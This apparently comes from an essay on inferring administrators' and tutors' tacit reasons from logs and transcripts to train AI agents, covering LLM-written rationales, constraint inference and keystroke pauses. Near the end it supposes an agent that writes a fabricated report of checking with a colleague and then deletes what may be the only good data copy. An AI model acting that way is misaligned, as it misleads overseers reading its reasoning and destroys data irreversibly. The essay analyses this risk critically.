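For each click, the researchers chose a screenshot from before the mouse began to move, so that a pointer already resting on a button wouldn't reveal the action to the model in training. Claude, however, knew the action when it wrote the reasons. It also reviewed its text against the screen and the action, which can catch a claim that the screen contradicts, but not one about what the person remembered or had asked somebody an hour earlier.

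### Guidance inferred from tutors' replies

A model can also read many sessions and write general guidance instead of a reason for each action. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) did this with maths tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. Their results are the best available evidence that a model can find things in experts' behaviour that interviews with them don't reveal.

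The data came from *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (2024), whose researchers collected 700 exchanges between tutors and pupils in the first five school grades. Each exchange ends with a pupil's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. Expert teachers then wrote what they would have said instead. The researchers also interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and condensed their answers into three steps: work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it.

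Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the exchanges to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract how the experts think. It produced an eight-step guide, which they compared with the three steps from the interviews in two studies.

In one study, GPT-4o replied to 122 new mistakes using either a guide based on transcripts or one based on interviews. The replies were scored from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. On average, replies using the transcript-based guide scored 0.246 higher than those using the interview-based guide and 0.675 higher than the experts' own replies. A guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any transcripts did no better than the interview-based one. When GPT-4o saw the transcripts but had to write exactly three steps, the guide's advantage over the interview-based one was too small to be statistically significant.

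The other study divided 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths among five conditions. Each wrote five replies, which the researchers compared with the experts' replies to the same mistakes. Without guidance, the novices scored 0.843 points below the experts. The interview guide reduced the gap to 0.429. The transcript guide reduced it by a further 0.517, which put the novices level with the experts or slightly above, although the estimate is too uncertain to show that they were equally good.

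These gains were mostly in tone. In the first study, the transcript guide's advantage was 0.448 points for caring and a statistically insignificant 0.170 for usefulness. In the second, the novices' gap in caring shrank by 0.818 points more with the transcript guide than with the interview guide, with no significant difference in usefulness. The wording of the guides may explain this. The transcript guide's instructions are to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and end with encouragement, while the interview guide lists "Encourage the student" as one of about ten possible strategies. About 60% of the novices' replies under the transcript guide opened with a phrase such as "Great job".

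GPT-4o wrote the guide, wrote the replies in the first study and did the main scoring in both, so the scores might have been biased towards its own habits. The researchers tested for this fairly thoroughly. Scoring with xAI's Grok gave similar results, as did repeating the first study with two Claude models doing all three jobs. Eight experienced tutors also rated 40 replies. Their rankings agreed well with GPT-4o's for caring (a correlation of 0.79) but less well for usefulness (0.54), which matters more to a pupil who is stuck. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, wrote guides that did not help at all.

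It is less clear that the guide contains tacit knowledge. Tips from a college's web page for tutors of any subject scored about as well overall, although the transcript guide was ahead by 0.404 in usefulness. Some of the guide's eight steps also cannot have come from the transcripts alone. Each record ends with a single reply from the tutor, yet the guide includes steps for checking afterwards that the pupil has understood and for closing with praise. GPT-4o probably added those steps from its general knowledge of teaching. They may be good advice, but they are not findings about these experts. The interview guide was also at a disadvantage because it lists categories, and a novice has to work out how to use them.

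Tutoring transcripts are better than shell logs for reconstructing an expert's reasons because they include the pupil's words. GPT-4o could read "He has 10 cookies left", the line the expert was responding to. A model that read 320 shell histories like the one from db03 would find that administrators log in, change directory and delete old copies. It might add a sensible step about asking colleagues first, but that step would come from advice it had read elsewhere, not from the histories.

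### What avoided commands can reveal

An administrator's abstentions and detours can reveal a rule even when her reasons are out of reach. If she repeatedly takes a slow route past a fast one, something probably stopped her from taking the fast one. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a calculation. They assume that the expert tends to choose routes that serve her known goal well, so that each route ξ has the probability

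*P*(ξ) = *e*^*R*(ξ) / *Z*

where *R*(ξ) is how well the route serves the goal and *Z* is the sum of *e*^*R* over all possible routes. A constraint forbids some routes and takes them out of *Z*, which makes the others more probable. If the forbidden routes had a combined probability of *m*, each recorded session becomes 1/(1 − *m*) times as probable. The method looks for the constraint that removes the most probability without forbidding anything the expert did.

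For example, suppose an administrator has to free the same amount of disk space on ten similar servers, and her only known goal is to finish quickly.

| Way to free the space | Expected share | Times she did it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the `exports` directory | 60% | 0 |
| Compress old logs | 29% | 7 |
| Clear the package caches | 10% | 3 |
| Move files to another disk | 1% | 0 |

Assuming a rule against deleting `exports` makes each session 2.5 times as probable, and all ten together about 9,500 times as probable. Assuming a rule against moving files makes the ten sessions only 1.1 times as probable, because she would hardly ever have moved them anyway. The method would therefore adopt the first rule but not the second, although she never did either. With a single server, the evidence for the first rule would also be weak.

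The method does not reveal why she leaves `exports` alone. The finance team may need it, or she may lack permission to delete it. An agent that learned the rule would leave the directory alone in either case, even in a new situation that made deletion attractive, where behaviour cloning could not be relied on to do so. But if finance needed the files only until the end of the quarter, the agent would still be keeping them years later, because it would not have learned when the rule expires.

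The calculation rests on several assumptions, and shell logs strain most of them:

- The researcher knows every available action and its effects. A history of commands does not even show that `exports` existed.
- The researcher knows the goal. If the administrator also wanted to keep the logs small, compressing them was no detour.
- She pursues the goal fairly efficiently and never breaks the rule. One mistaken deletion of `exports` in the records would rule the constraint out.
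- The sessions are independent. Ten servers cleaned from the same runbook are closer to one observation than to ten.
- The list of possible rules is limited in advance. Otherwise the best-scoring answer forbids everything that she did not happen to do.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on this method. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the approach with the same assumptions, that the goals are known and the demonstrations are flawless.

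Scobee and Sastry tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. They first recorded people crossing the empty room to learn how people normally walked. From the later paths, the method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three patches of clear floor as forbidden. In their simulations, false rules like these became more common when there were few demonstrations. This is a problem for rare and dangerous commands, which also lack an equivalent of the empty room for comparison.

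A session recording that showed her typing `rm -rf exports` and then erasing it would be more direct evidence that she considered the deletion, though it would not show what changed her mind.

### Pauses before risky commands

In the recording from db03, 4.21 seconds pass before the administrator presses Enter. The pause can be weak evidence that she checked something. Suppose a reader starts out 80% confident that she reread the host name. Suppose also that a pause this long occurs in 90% of sessions in which an administrator rereads it and in 30% of those in which she does not, perhaps because the phone rings. The pause then raises the reader's confidence to about 92%. If such pauses were equally common in both kinds of session, the reader's confidence would stay at 80%.

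These rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain without filming people. It is more practical to compare the administrator's pauses before different commands. If she usually waits half a second before entering `ls` and four seconds before entering an `rm` command of similar length, something different happens before the deletions. She may be checking the prompt, working out the path or simply feeling nervous. A glance at a host name can take well under a second, so the absence of a pause is only weak evidence that she didn't check.

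A long pause does not prove that an administrator checked the work well either. Christine paused over both her first script and the wrong backup line and missed the mistake each time.

Many training sets lose the timing of key presses. OpenCUA's processing, for example, merges consecutive key presses into a single piece of text, which removes the gaps between them. Keeping the gaps alone would not help an agent much. An agent that learned to wait four seconds before each `rm` would copy the administrator's delay but not the check she made during it. The developer would have to decide what the pause meant and replace it with something the agent can do, such as running `hostname`. The timing is more useful for choosing which moments to ask the administrator about while she still remembers them.

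### Two reasons for the same deletion

Here are two reconstructions of the session on db03.

The cautious version of the reasoning is, "This server is retired, its replacement has the live data, and a colleague says nobody needs the old copy, so I can delete it."

The tidy version of the reasoning is "The name ends in `.old`, so this directory is left over from an upgrade. I can delete it to free some space."

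Suppose the cautious and tidy versions both raise the student's probability of the deletion from 0.5 to 0.95. Both get the same score, 0.64, and both fit the recorded commands perfectly. Now suppose an agent is working on db07, a live server where replication stopped last night and `main.old` holds the data from before yesterday's upgrade. An agent that learned the cautious version leaves the directory alone and asks somebody, while one that learned the tidy version deletes what may be the only good copy.

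More sessions like the one on db03 would not show which version is true, because both versions predict the same actions in all of them. A recorded session in which the predictions differ would help, such as one where the administrator finds an `.old` directory on a live server and leaves it. Scobee and Sastry describe the general problem that infinitely many goals can fit the same behaviour. Their simplest example is a goal that values every outcome at zero, which makes any behaviour optimal. The cautious version is true here only because the example stipulates it, and the hurried colleague may well have been thinking of the tidy one.

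The two versions imply different traces elsewhere, since we would expect a message in the team's chat only if the cautious one were true. A model that proposes reasons can therefore be useful for suggesting where to look, but the evidence for the check would be the message, if it is found, and not the model's score.

### Whether the reason has to be the real one

A developer who wants an agent that behaves well might reply that any reason that produces good behaviour is a good reason, whatever the administrator was thinking. LeAct supports this view. A poker solver chooses its moves by computing probabilities over many rounds of simulated play, not by thinking about strong hands, so every verbal explanation of its moves is false as an account of how it chose them. The students still played better after learning from the right explanations. The tutoring guide also helped novices, whether or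 not any expert had ever gone through eight steps.

The reply is sound for reasons that state a rule, but not for reasons that report an event. "Delete an old copy only after finding out that nobody needs it" is good advice even if this administrator never thought of it in those words. But a clone trained on "A colleague says that nobody needs the old copy", followed by `rm`, learns to write that sentence and then delete. On db07 it may write the sentence without having asked anybody, and then delete the copy on that basis. A supervisor who reads its reasoning will also see a report of a check that never took place. This danger is small in poker, because the cards are in front of the student and a false claim about them is easy to catch.

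The developer also needs a way to find out which reasons are useful. The game researchers could compute how much a perfect opponent would win, and Cho and colleagues at least had a score for each reply. A log from db03 shows that the deletion succeeded, but not whether anybody missed the data. If the developer judges reasons only by whether they predict the recorded command, the cautious and tidy versions are equally useful, and the developer won't see that they disagree about db07 until an agent reaches db07.

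She can avoid much of the trouble by having the model write that the agent needs to know whether anybody still uses the directory, instead of reporting that a colleague agreed. The next step in the example can then be a question in the chat. Since the log contains no such question, she has to build a practice environment with a colleague who answers it and sometimes says yes, so that the agent actually checks even if the administrator did not.

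The reply doesn't help an auditor who wants to know whether the administrator checked before she deleted the data, because a good reason she could have had doesn't show that she checked.
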